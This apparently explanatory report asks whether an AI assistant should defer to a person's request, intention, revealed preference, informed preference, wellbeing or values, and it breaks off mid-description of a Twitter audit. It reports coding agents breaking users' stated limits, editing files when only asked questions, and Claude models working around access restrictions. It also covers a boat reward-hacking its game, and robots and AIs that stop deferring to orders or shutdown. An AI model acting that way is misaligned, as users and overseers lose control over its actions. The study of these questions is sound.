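# Requests, Preferences or Values: At Which Level Should an AI Assistant Defer to a Person?

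## What levels of wanting are there, and what does it mean to defer to one?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and carries out tasks for its user. AI alignment researchers try to make such programs act in line with what people want or value. That aim is ambiguous even for a single person, because the right answer may differ depending on whether the assistant goes by what she types, what she means, what she usually chooses, what she would choose with better information, what she cares about or what keeps her healthy.

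A student asks an assistant to write a scholarship essay that is due tonight. That is her *request*. Her *intention* is the result she has in mind, an essay she can submit in her own voice. She has often had the choice between finished text and coaching and has always taken the finished text, which suggests a *revealed preference* for it. She does not know that she will be interviewed about the essay. If she did, she would want an outline to write from. That is her *informed preference*, what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. She also thinks becoming a writer is worthwhile and judges her own wants by that ambition, so it is one of her *values*. Sleep is a *need*, because going without it harms her whether or not she wants it.

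| If the assistant serves her… | …it does this |
|---|---|
| request | writes a complete essay at once |
| intention | asks for an old essay or a few facts about her, then writes in her voice |
| revealed preference | hands over finished text and offers no coaching |
| informed preference | gives her an outline that she can write up and defend in the interview |
| value | has her write a draft, and comments on it |
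| need | picks whatever gets her to bed soonest |

Rows further down the table do not always differ more from what she typed. Her need for sleep favors getting finished text quickly, as her request does, while her ambition to write would keep her working past midnight. No single row amounts to her *wellbeing*, meaning how well her life goes for her. Sleep, the scholarship and learning to write may all be part of it, and philosophers disagree about what else is. If someone asked her which kind of help she preferred, her answer, called a *stated preference*, might not match any of the rows.

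### Six targets for an assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, listed six such levels that later work has adopted. He noticed that well-known statements of the goal of alignment differ, with one naming what we really desire, another human values, and a third the user's intentions. An agent aligned with a person's instructions does what she tells it to do, while one aligned with her expressed intentions does what she means it to do. An agent aligned with her revealed preferences does what her behavior shows she prefers, and one aligned with her informed preferences does what she would want from it if she were rational and had the facts. An agent aligned with her interest or wellbeing does what is objectively best for her. Finally, an agent aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, by the standards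 of an individual or a society.

Gabriel moves from one target to the next by finding a fault in each. Instructions can be taken too literally, as when King Midas got what he asked for. Intentions can be misinformed, behavior can reflect addiction, and a rational person with all the facts may still want to harm herself. Her interest isn't a sufficient guide either, because she might benefit from theft. He concludes that instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences should not be the target on their own. Fixed limits on what an agent may do would help, but he prefers principles that let people direct the agent within a moral framework that people with different beliefs can endorse. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which lets people act as they wish unless someone else would come to harm.

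A principle of this kind settles only part of the student's case. It would stop the assistant from helping her defraud the scholarship committee, but it leaves everything else to her. The assistant would still have to decide whether to defer to the request she typed or to the request for an outline that she would make if she knew about the interview.

Gabriel uses *values* to mean moral standards. An assistant aligned with values in this sense would ask whether a ghostwritten essay deceives the committee, and would give little weight to the student's ambition to become a writer. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe two broader usages. In philosophy, value is generally what ought to be promoted in the world, while in technology design it is more loosely whatever matters to people in their lives, especially in ethics. In the rest of this report, a *value*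 is something a person holds to be worth caring about and uses to judge her own wants. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, reports that researchers often use the terms intentions, preferences, instructions and values interchangeably.

Gabriel discusses his six targets mainly for one person and one agent, and Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical work does the same. The question of deference is also about one person and one assistant. The committee's interest in honest essays and the conflicting values of millions of other users matter here only where they restrict what the assistant may do for this student.

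*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead divides wanting by the person's psychology, into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. It argues that all four change over time and take shape partly through interaction. The student may therefore prefer finished text partly because assistants have made it so easy to get. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, so asking the student "essay or outline?" may help form the preference the assistant is trying to learn. Much of the research that Kanwal and Tran collect predates chat assistants, so it supports the general claim better than it supports any estimate of how far an assistant reshapes what its users want.

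### How human judgments enter training

Developers influence which of these levels an assistant defers to through training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which gives it a broad base of information, and then refine it in a second stage called post-training. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that a program can check for correctness. A program can't check a scholarship essay this way, so for that kind of help they rely on people's judgments. Typically, a person makes a *preference comparison* by reading two answers to the same prompt and recording which is better. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on many such records to score new answers, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement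 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, still pays workers for what it calls "preference selection", according to its documentation for the 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the same document, post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a written constitution. A worker who marks a finished essay as better than an outline may be going by the request, by personal taste or by a guess about what is good for students, but the recorded choice is the same in each case.

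### Authority and evidence

To *defer* to someone is to act on what she says even when one would judge differently. But there are two ways of acting on what a person says, and they can produce the same behavior for a while.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, uses two hospital patients to distinguish two ways a refusal can be decisive. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the small risks and the large benefits, and he refuses. Carl needs the same tube and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, does not grasp the risks and suspects his doctor of a conspiracy, so a surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose each man goes without the tube because he does not want it. Groll calls Bob's refusal structurally decisive because the doctor no longer gets to decide based on what would be good for Bob. Carl's refusal can be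 at most "substantially decisive". His surrogate weighs it with everything else that bears on his good, and it may outweigh all the rest, perhaps because surgery against his will would be traumatic or because having some control over his life is itself good for him.

Since getting his way can be part of Carl's good, his will is a little more than evidence about that good. But someone else still weighs his will in making the judgment, whereas Bob makes the judgment himself.

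Someone who knows that a claim is false gains no reason to believe it from hearing it asserted, but they can still have a reason to comply with a demand that they know will do no good. Groll uses this contrast to explain why Bob's authority does not shrink as his doctor grows more confident that Bob is mistaken.

Treating someone's word as authority still allows you to argue with them. Bob's doctor may try to change his mind, and the assistant may tell the student about the interview before writing anything. If she still wants the essay, an assistant that treats her word as authority writes it, while one that treats her word as evidence considers what her insistence indicates, perhaps only that she is tired, and might send the outline anyway. The second assistant might also send the essay if it judged that best for her overall. In Groll's terms, it would still not be respecting her will,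 even if her wanting the essay tipped the balance.

The comparison with Bob is imperfect because he refuses something a doctor would do to his body, whereas the student asks for help, and people who ask for help usually leave the other party free to say no. Philosophers disagree about whether a request gives the hearer a reason to act beyond what it reveals about the speaker's wishes. Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, argues that it does. On his view, a person who asks a colleague to read a draft gives the colleague a new reason to read it. Weltman (2022), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, defends the opposing "epistemic account". A request for the salt informs the hearer that the speaker wants it, and the hearer would have the same reason to pass it after learning this some other way. Weltman admits that "almost nobody likes the epistemic account", and he cites Mark Lance and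 Quill Kukla's objection that treating a request as mere evidence of the speaker's desires is a way of defying it.

On Weltman's account, a wish that the assistant infers from the student's history should count as much as one she types, if the assistant is equally sure of both. On Enoch's, the typed request adds something that an inferred wish lacks. On either account, she has the authority to turn down coaching, because the essay and the evening are hers. Her authority is therefore clearest when she refuses something or chooses among kinds of help that the assistant is willing to give.

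### Deeper targets, more inference

Deferring at any level takes some inference. Even to obey a request, the assistant has to work out what the student's words mean, as Bob's doctor does. That inference serves her decision, but further down the levels inference starts to replace it. To identify a revealed preference, the assistant needs a record of her past choices and an assumption about what they show. For an informed preference, it has to imagine a better-informed version of her and predict what that person would say. For her wellbeing, it needs a view about what makes a life go well. As more of the answer comes from the assistant's own reasoning, she decides less of it, until her words are only part of the evidence about what is good for her.

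A person can regain some control by stating her deeper preferences and values herself. Suppose she told the assistant last month to withhold finished text because she wants to learn to write. Withholding it would then serve her value and follow her instruction. If she asks for finished text tonight, the assistant has two conflicting instructions from her and must decide which has authority.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) mathematically models a machine that treats orders purely as evidence of what a person wants. The person knows what she wants and the robot does not, but she sometimes orders the wrong action. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. One robot carries out every order. Another uses her orders to estimate what she wants and takes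 the best action according to that estimate. The second robot's "autonomy advantage" is the expected extra reward to her from its choice of action, compared with following the order.

That advantage can exceed zero only if the robot sometimes disobeys, and the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were already optimal and the person's orders no longer affected what it did.

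These results assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. When the model lacks features that she cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can serve her worse than if it simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore want designers to err on the side of obedience for now. An assistant whose model of the student included deadlines and grades but not the wish to sound like oneself could confidently make this mistake.

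Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, raises a related difficulty about switching an AI off. Suppose an AI accepts shutdown because people know something about its proper goal that it does not. It would tend to do even better by observing them to learn that goal, and once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. An AI that defers to people's authority does not lose its reason in this way, because the reason never depended on its ignorance.

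*Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents DAWN, a system that infers users' motivations from unstructured records of their interactions and generates actions to suit them. The paper lists *paternalism*, overriding or bypassing a person's judgment about her own affairs for her own good, among the risks. It also warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgments behind them. As one remedy, it suggests letting users edit the proposed output or supply the first idea themselves. The student would then see the outline as a proposal, and could turn it down and take the essay.

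## Why not simply do what the person asked?

People rarely put everything they want into a request, because they expect the listener to fill in the rest. If an assistant follows only the words, the result can match them exactly and still be useless or harmful. Following a request to the letter does have advantages, since the person chose the words, anyone can check the result against them, and the assistant doesn't need an opinion about her life.

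### Taking words too literally

In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god Bacchus grants the king a wish, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. His bread and wine turn to gold when he tries to eat and drink, so he begs the god to take the gift back. A human servant would have known that the king still wanted to eat. AI researchers use the story as a warning about machines that pursue a stated goal and nothing else.

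*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a program that did what it was trained to do but not what its developers wanted. OpenAI trained it to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Most people see the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game, however, awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. Instead, the boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

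The boat had only the score to go on, so it could not work out that the score stood for something else. Today's assistants have learned a great deal from their training text about what people usually mean. If the student from the previous section asks for a scholarship essay, she will get one on the right topic and in full sentences without specifying either. The assistant fills in what she leaves out, but it can do so wrongly.

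### From words to intention

Suppose she pastes in a draft and types, "This is 650 words and the limit is 500," without asking for anything. In lectures he gave in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners interpret such remarks. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice means saying as much as the conversation requires and no more, saying what she believes to be true, staying relevant and being clear. If her words alone would fall short of this, they look for an unstated thought that would make the remark cooperative. Here the student knows that the assistant can shorten a text, and her remark would be pointless if she wanted nothing done about the length. So she probably wants the draft cut to 500 words. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an *implicature*.

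The same reasoning limits what a listener may add. We expect a speaker who wants more to say more, so "fix the commas in the second paragraph" suggests leaving the other paragraphs alone. A speaker can also cancel an implicature. If the student adds "don't cut anything yet", the assistant can no longer infer that she wants cuts, however sensible that inference was, and cutting the draft anyway would go against what she said.

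Some of what she wants is too obvious for her to mention. She expects the essay to be true and free of plagiarized sentences, and she expects the assistant to leave the other files in her folder as they were, although she probably isn't thinking about any of this. Gabriel expects an agent that grasps intentions to know that it should not destroy property during mundane tasks. He thinks this may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that people rely on to understand implied meanings. Nearly everyone shares most of these standards, so the assistant can apply them without knowing much about her.

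Other details are missing because she hasn't decided them. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom Gabriel cites on this point, argues that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial, and that people fill in the details later as needed. The student intends to submit an essay tonight, but she may have no view about which story should open it. If she has none, the assistant has to choose for her or get her to choose. What she has already decided still narrows the choice. On Bratman's account, later steps have to fit the rest of the plan, so the opening must leave room for everything else in 500 words and be ready by midnight.

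Software developers work in much the same way with coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that developers rarely specify a task completely at the start. They refine it turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. Tang and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 of them. In 26.95% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44.10% of those misreadings began with a request that left out something important. One agent, for instance, took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through.

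Excessive literalism is not one of the study's seven main categories. An error like the one in the Midas story would presumably count as a misreading, but Tang and colleagues describe the misreadings they found as plausible guesses about underspecified requests. Their percentages are shares of the complaints, so they don't show how often agents misread requests. They also leave out problems that developers fixed without complaining.

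### Reading too much into a request

A student who asks an assistant to polish a paragraph may get back a different one that is smoother but no longer in her voice. The assistant has taken her small request as a sign that she wants a better essay, and has pursued that larger aim instead. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, agents went beyond the scope of the request in 10.20% of episodes. In 38.33%, they broke a limit the developer had explicitly stated, which was the most common complaint. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken limits made up a growing share of complaints.

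Some agents also treat a question as an instruction. Lim and Neo (2026) measured this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions short and had another AI model continue each one as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Although no question asked for a change, Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and that the model had already implemented it.

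In another session, the user asked about a better way to handle software builds. Kimi K3's written reasoning included the line "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and the model then edited a file. Grice described this kind of inference, and it is often correct, since a person who asks "can you fix this?" usually wants it fixed. But a user who asks how to improve something may want to see the options before anyone changes it.

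The counts include some trivial edits. A person checked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, all involving changes to comments or documents that the checker considered immaterial. If such edits were excluded, only about 55% of the flagged cases would count, although Lim and Neo defined the error as any edit to a file. Even a harmless edit shows that the model took a question as permission to act.

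Stating limits makes an agent much less likely to overstep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that contained some trash and the only backup of important passwords. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the limits were stated, but did so in 17.1% of runs when they weren't. An agent's restraint can thus depend heavily on a sentence that most users would never think to write. These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because Qu and colleagues built a trap into every scenario. Agents also overstepped more in three products that let them carry on by default (5.4% to 27.7% of runs) than in one that asks before continuing (0.2% to 4.5%).

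Doing more than the person spelled out isn't always a mistake. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) compared the changes made by 18 recent models with those of human developers solving the same problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 programming tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Goel and colleagues then undid each block of changes separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. Of all the edits beyond the necessary code, 61% added or changed tests and another 13% were documentation, and many developers would welcome both.

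How the agents compare with developers depends on how one decides which edits are needed. Under a stricter check, which also looked at whether undoing a block changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developer's own fix, the agents were 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. When Goel and colleagues probed the agents' unneeded code, 89% of it changed what the program did, so a user who accepted it would get behavior the task did not call for. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, most of the extra edits were code. A passing test doesn't show whether the person wanted the change, and a scholarship essay has no tests, so the student would have to compare the two versions line by line to find out what the assistant had done to her paragraph.

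Agents with internet access can bypass limits that other people have set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions, for example to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The company says the real-world impact was minimal.

### The case for stopping at the intention

An assistant can avoid both errors by aiming at the result the person has in mind. It would go beyond her words where they fall short of that result, and stop once it had achieved it. Many alignment researchers describe their goal in similar terms. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He calls this *intent alignment* in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research.

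The intent in that phrase is the AI's. If an assistant buys the student apples, wrongly thinking she prefers them to oranges, Christiano would still call it aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Learning more about her would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He also concedes that "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". It might mean the result the student has in mind tonight or something she would want only after long reflection. His definition therefore allows an assistant to go no deeper than her intention, but doesn't require this.

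The words "wants it to do" help more with this case. The student wants to become a writer and may want her teacher to push her toward that, but it doesn't follow that she wants her assistant to. If the assistant withheld the essay for the sake of her ambition, it would serve one of her wants by doing something she doesn't want *it* to do. People ordinarily decide whom to involve in which of their aims, and an assistant that acts on a person's intention and goes no further leaves that decision with them.

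Stopping there also makes an assistant easier to predict. In its account of the boat, OpenAI appeals to the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. The student knows what she is trying to do, so she can roughly predict what an assistant with the same aim will do. If it aimed at her wellbeing, she would have to guess what it considers good for her, and it might answer the same request with an essay one night and advice to go to bed the next.

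She can also correct it easily, because she can compare what she gets with what she had in mind. She can't make that comparison for a claim about what a better-informed version of herself would want. In 90.50% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the developer lost only effort or trust, and there was no lasting damage. Where the logs showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it after an objection in 91.49% of cases and noticed the mistake on its own in only about 3%. So correction works, but it nearly always depends on the person noticing the mistake, and an objection can't undo some kinds of damage, such as the deletion of a password file.

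Responsibility is also clearer when the assistant does what the person asked. If the student submits the essay she asked for and does badly in the interview, she made that choice, at least if the assistant told her what it knew. If the assistant instead sends an outline for her own good and she misses the deadline, she suffers the consequences of someone else's decision. She could reasonably blame the assistant's developer, who doesn't know her circumstances that evening.

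Finally, an assistant that stops at the intention needs to infer relatively little about the person. Tang and colleagues limited their study to instructions and intentions, and left out preferences, desires, interests and values, because they couldn't judge these reliably from chat logs. An assistant that meets someone in a single conversation has much the same evidence. It still has to make some of these judgments. Gabriel points out that an instruction can refer directly to values, as "do what is best for everyone" does. And to write in the student's voice, the assistant has to know something about how she likes to sound. But the request determines how much it needs to know.

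### Mistaken and unformed intentions

People also form intentions based on false beliefs. Suppose the student asks for 650 words because she has misread the limit, which is 500. An assistant that followed her request literally would get her disqualified. But she also intends the essay to be eligible, so the assistant can tell that the number is a mistake. It can point this out and offer a 500-word version without needing a view about what is good for her. Many false beliefs can be handled this way because they are about how to achieve something the person is plainly trying to do.

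The interview is a harder case. If the assistant writes the essay in her voice and she submits it on time, she will get exactly the result she intended, but she may regret it when the committee asks her about the essay. Nothing in her intention makes the essay a mistake, so the assistant has to appeal to her informed preference to call it one.

Someone who thinks the assistant should defer only as far as a person's intention can reply that it should tell her the missing fact, and she will then keep her intention or form a new one. That works well when the fact is simple and the assistant is sure of it, but less well when she needs experience, such as having to defend to an interviewer an essay she didn't write.

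In other cases there is no intention to follow. Gabriel expects powerful systems to work too fast for continuous direction and to meet situations nobody foresaw. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may have forgotten that the password backup is there, and so have no intention about whether to keep it. A common standard settles that case, since hardly anyone wants to lose the only copy of something important. A request to "make this better" leaves more undecided. The person may find out what she wants only when she sees a new version, and the first version she sees will influence what she comes to want. The assistant therefore can't choose which version to show her just by following her intention.

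Suppose the student could open her essay with either of two true stories, one about her grandmother's illness and one about a summer job. The story about her grandmother is more moving, but she has never considered whether she wants strangers to read it. The assistant could ask her, and Christiano would have it decide whether to by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. If she has already gone to bed and the deadline is midnight, the assistant can't ask, and she has no intention about this for it to follow. Its best evidence may be which stories she chose to tell in her earlier essays.

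## Do a person's choices show what they want?

Suppose none of the student's earlier essays mentions her family. She may prefer to keep her grandmother's illness private, but she may also have left her family out because a teacher told her to, or because those essays were about chemistry. The assistant would be guessing at her reason if it opened with the summer job to protect her privacy.

### Revealed preference

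The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. Economists had explained purchases by utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody can observe. Samuelson was ready to "dispense with the utility concept, and its vestigial remnants" (quoted in Beck 2024). If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee, her choice reveals a preference for tea. Under his *weak axiom*, she must not choose coffee on another day when tea is also available.

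*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys a more general result that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A consumer's purchases fit some stable ranking of goods if and only if they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. An economist can therefore check years of purchases for consistency without asking the shopper anything. Passing the test shows only that someone with a stable goal *could* have made these choices. A smoker who buys a pack every day can pass even if she regrets each purchase.

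In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973) criticized the practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells an example he made famous, in which a guest sees one apple left on the table and takes nothing. She wants the apple but doesn't want to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices look inconsistent, but they make sense to anyone who knows about table manners.

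Defenders of revealed preference can reply that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so the guest is consistent after all. But to describe the options this way, they have to know how she saw them. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this limited appeal to a person's mind and argues that preferences can still be patterns in behavior. Other defenders, whose case Hédoin (2016) assesses in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, answer that the theory never ruled out motives. These replies may save the theory for economics, but an assistant would still have to find out how a person sees her options. The student who takes finished text three hours before a deadline may not be making the same choice as when she takes it on a free afternoon.

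### Inferring a reward from behavior

AI researchers face the same problem when they want a program to learn a person's goals by watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and looks for a score, called a *reward*, that would explain it, whereas OpenAI's boat program started with a score and found behavior that earned a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the observed behavior was optimal.

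Even then, many rewards fit the person's behavior. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because no choice can be a mistake if every outcome is worth zero. Ng and Russell therefore had to add further criteria for choosing among the candidates.

People also make mistakes, and researchers commonly allow for them with the noisy-choice formula that *Should Robots be Obedient?* used, written here with β multiplying the reward instead of dividing it:

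P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here *a* is one of the person's options, P(a) is the probability that she picks it, and R(a) is its reward, or how much she wants what it brings. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each option is its value of exp(βR(a)) divided by the sum of those values over all the options. β measures how reliably she picks what she wants most. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that she picks the option she wants most approaches 1.

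Suppose the student chose finished text in nine of ten sessions and coaching in the other. The formula fits this record if exp(β × gap) = 9, where the gap is how much more she wants finished text. So β × gap is about 2.2. She may have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or a weak one and choose carefully. Either way, the formula implies that she prefers finished text.

### The smoker who wants to quit

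That conclusion depends on her mistakes being random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Random slips can't explain a daily habit, so a program using the formula would conclude that she wants to smoke. It could accurately predict when she smokes and still be wrong about what she values.

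Extending the formula slightly shows why more observations of the same kind don't help. Let D be how much more she wants to smoke than to abstain, and let T be the pull of a craving she would rather not have. If she smokes on nine occasions out of ten and β is 1, then D + T must be about 2.2. She may want to smoke (D = 2.2, T = 0), or she may want to quit but be weak-willed (D = −1, T = 3.2). Both explanations predict that she smokes equally often, so watching her for longer can't distinguish between them.

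Evans and colleagues try to separate what people choose from what they want by modeling temptation. In their model, people discount a reward that is d days away by dividing its value by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. A person with k = 1 prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth about $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23). When day 30 arrives, she will change her mind and take the $100.

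This kind of impatience can show in the route a person takes. One simulated person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Someone who simply preferred donuts would have little reason to take either route, because they could have gone to the nearest donut shop. In one test, the simulated diner ate donuts two times out of three, but the program still estimated a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the café. A version that allowed only for random error inferred a preference for donuts. A smoker who avoids the street with the tobacconist gives similar evidence of what they want.

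The program can interpret these clues only because its designers specified what temptation looks like and which of the person's wants to count as the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't infer such assumptions from behavior. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all her biases and skill. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behavior, because a planner could produce the same behavior whatever the reward is.

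Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. In one, the smoker is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. In another, she is perfectly *anti*-rational and always does what she wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that both are simpler than any realistic account of a person with particular goals and weaknesses. Reversing every goal and every piece of planning in a realistic account also produces another explanation of about the same complexity. The argument about simplicity is partly informal because it depends on the computer language used to measure complexity. The basic theorem does not depend on that language, and it holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

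The theorem also applies when she says "I want to quit", because speaking is also behavior. An observer has to assume that she is sincere and that her calm judgment counts for more than her craving. People often make the same assumptions about each other, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that we share standards for what counts as irrational. An assistant trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of these standards, so it would not seriously consider that the smoker wants the opposite of everything she does. But people disagree about whether a particular smoker is weak-willed or just enjoys smoking, and in such cases the assistant's answer comes from its assumptions.

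The assumptions can also be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say they think a simple model practically cannot capture how preferences lead to behavior. They work out exactly how far a person's behavior can depart from each of the standard models before the model leads to faulty conclusions about her reward.

### Stating a preference or showing it

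An assistant could avoid many of these problems by asking the person what she prefers. A stated preference can cover situations she has never faced and can include her reasons, but its accuracy depends on how well she can describe what she wants.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods in an experiment on risky choices. Each of their 267 subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then chose from 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's first 13 choices and another copy only her written instructions, then counted how often each copy predicted her later choices.

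Subjects had a financial reason to instruct the agents well, because a random draw decided whether each subject's bonus came from one of her own later choices or from a choice an agent had made for her. While making their later choices, subjects did not know that Ellis and Huang would compare those choices with the agents' predictions, so they had no reason to stick to their written rules for the sake of consistency.

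The agent that saw a subject's past choices predicted 74% of the later ones, and the agent with written instructions predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the subject got 65%, so past choices added nine percentage points and instructions added six. Just two difficult or revealing past choices did as well as a whole set of instructions. The results differed greatly between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for 27%.

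Most of the gap seems to arise because people find it hard to write about their preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions from a subject's choices, an agent using them reached 73%. Those instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' own averaged 239. Choices also had a larger advantage for people who more often break the standard rules of rational choice. For example, someone might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. This combination breaks the rules because the second pair only divides both chances by four. People who choose this way have a more complicated preference to describe.

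Subjects were poor judges of which method predicted them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly more than chance. Letting the student decide whether her assistant learns from her history or her instructions would respect her choice, but might not help the assistant understand her.

Models also differ in which kind of evidence they favor. When an agent had both a subject's choices and her instructions, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. So two assistants could give the same person's instructions different weight, even though she never asked them to.

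The experiment can't settle whether choices show what people want, because it uses later choices as the correct answer. By that standard, the smoker's record of smoking would be a very good guide to her preferences, and an instruction to help her quit would count as a bad prediction. This matters less for lotteries, where few people regard their own choices as lapses. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preference may be unclear when impatience or a wish to look good makes what they say differ from what they do.

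### Engagement and considered preference

Online platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent watching, and so treat what users do as a sign of what they want to see.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The user's expected benefit from a visit and the expected number of items she views are:

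benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The average value of an item to her reflective self is v, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W to her. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Each item hooks her impulsive self with probability p. In each formula, the part with q describes the time before she has had enough, and the part with p describes the extra items she views after that. Each extra item gives her nothing and uses time worth W.

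Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. If nothing hooks her impulsive self (p = 0), she views five items on average and gains 5. If the platform raises p to 0.8, she views nine items and gains only 1. At p = 5/6 she views ten and gains nothing, and if p rises any further she stops visiting. If the platform instead keeps p at zero and raises q to 0.9 by offering content that holds her real interest longer, she also views ten items but gains 10. A platform that measures only the length of her visits can't tell whether her ten items gained her 10 or nothing, even if it wants to make her happy.

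More engagement isn't always a bad sign in this model, since some content appeals to both selves. Kleinberg and colleagues measure a person's welfare by her reflective self's preferences. They assume this is the right measure rather than inferring it from her behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid assumptions of this kind.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

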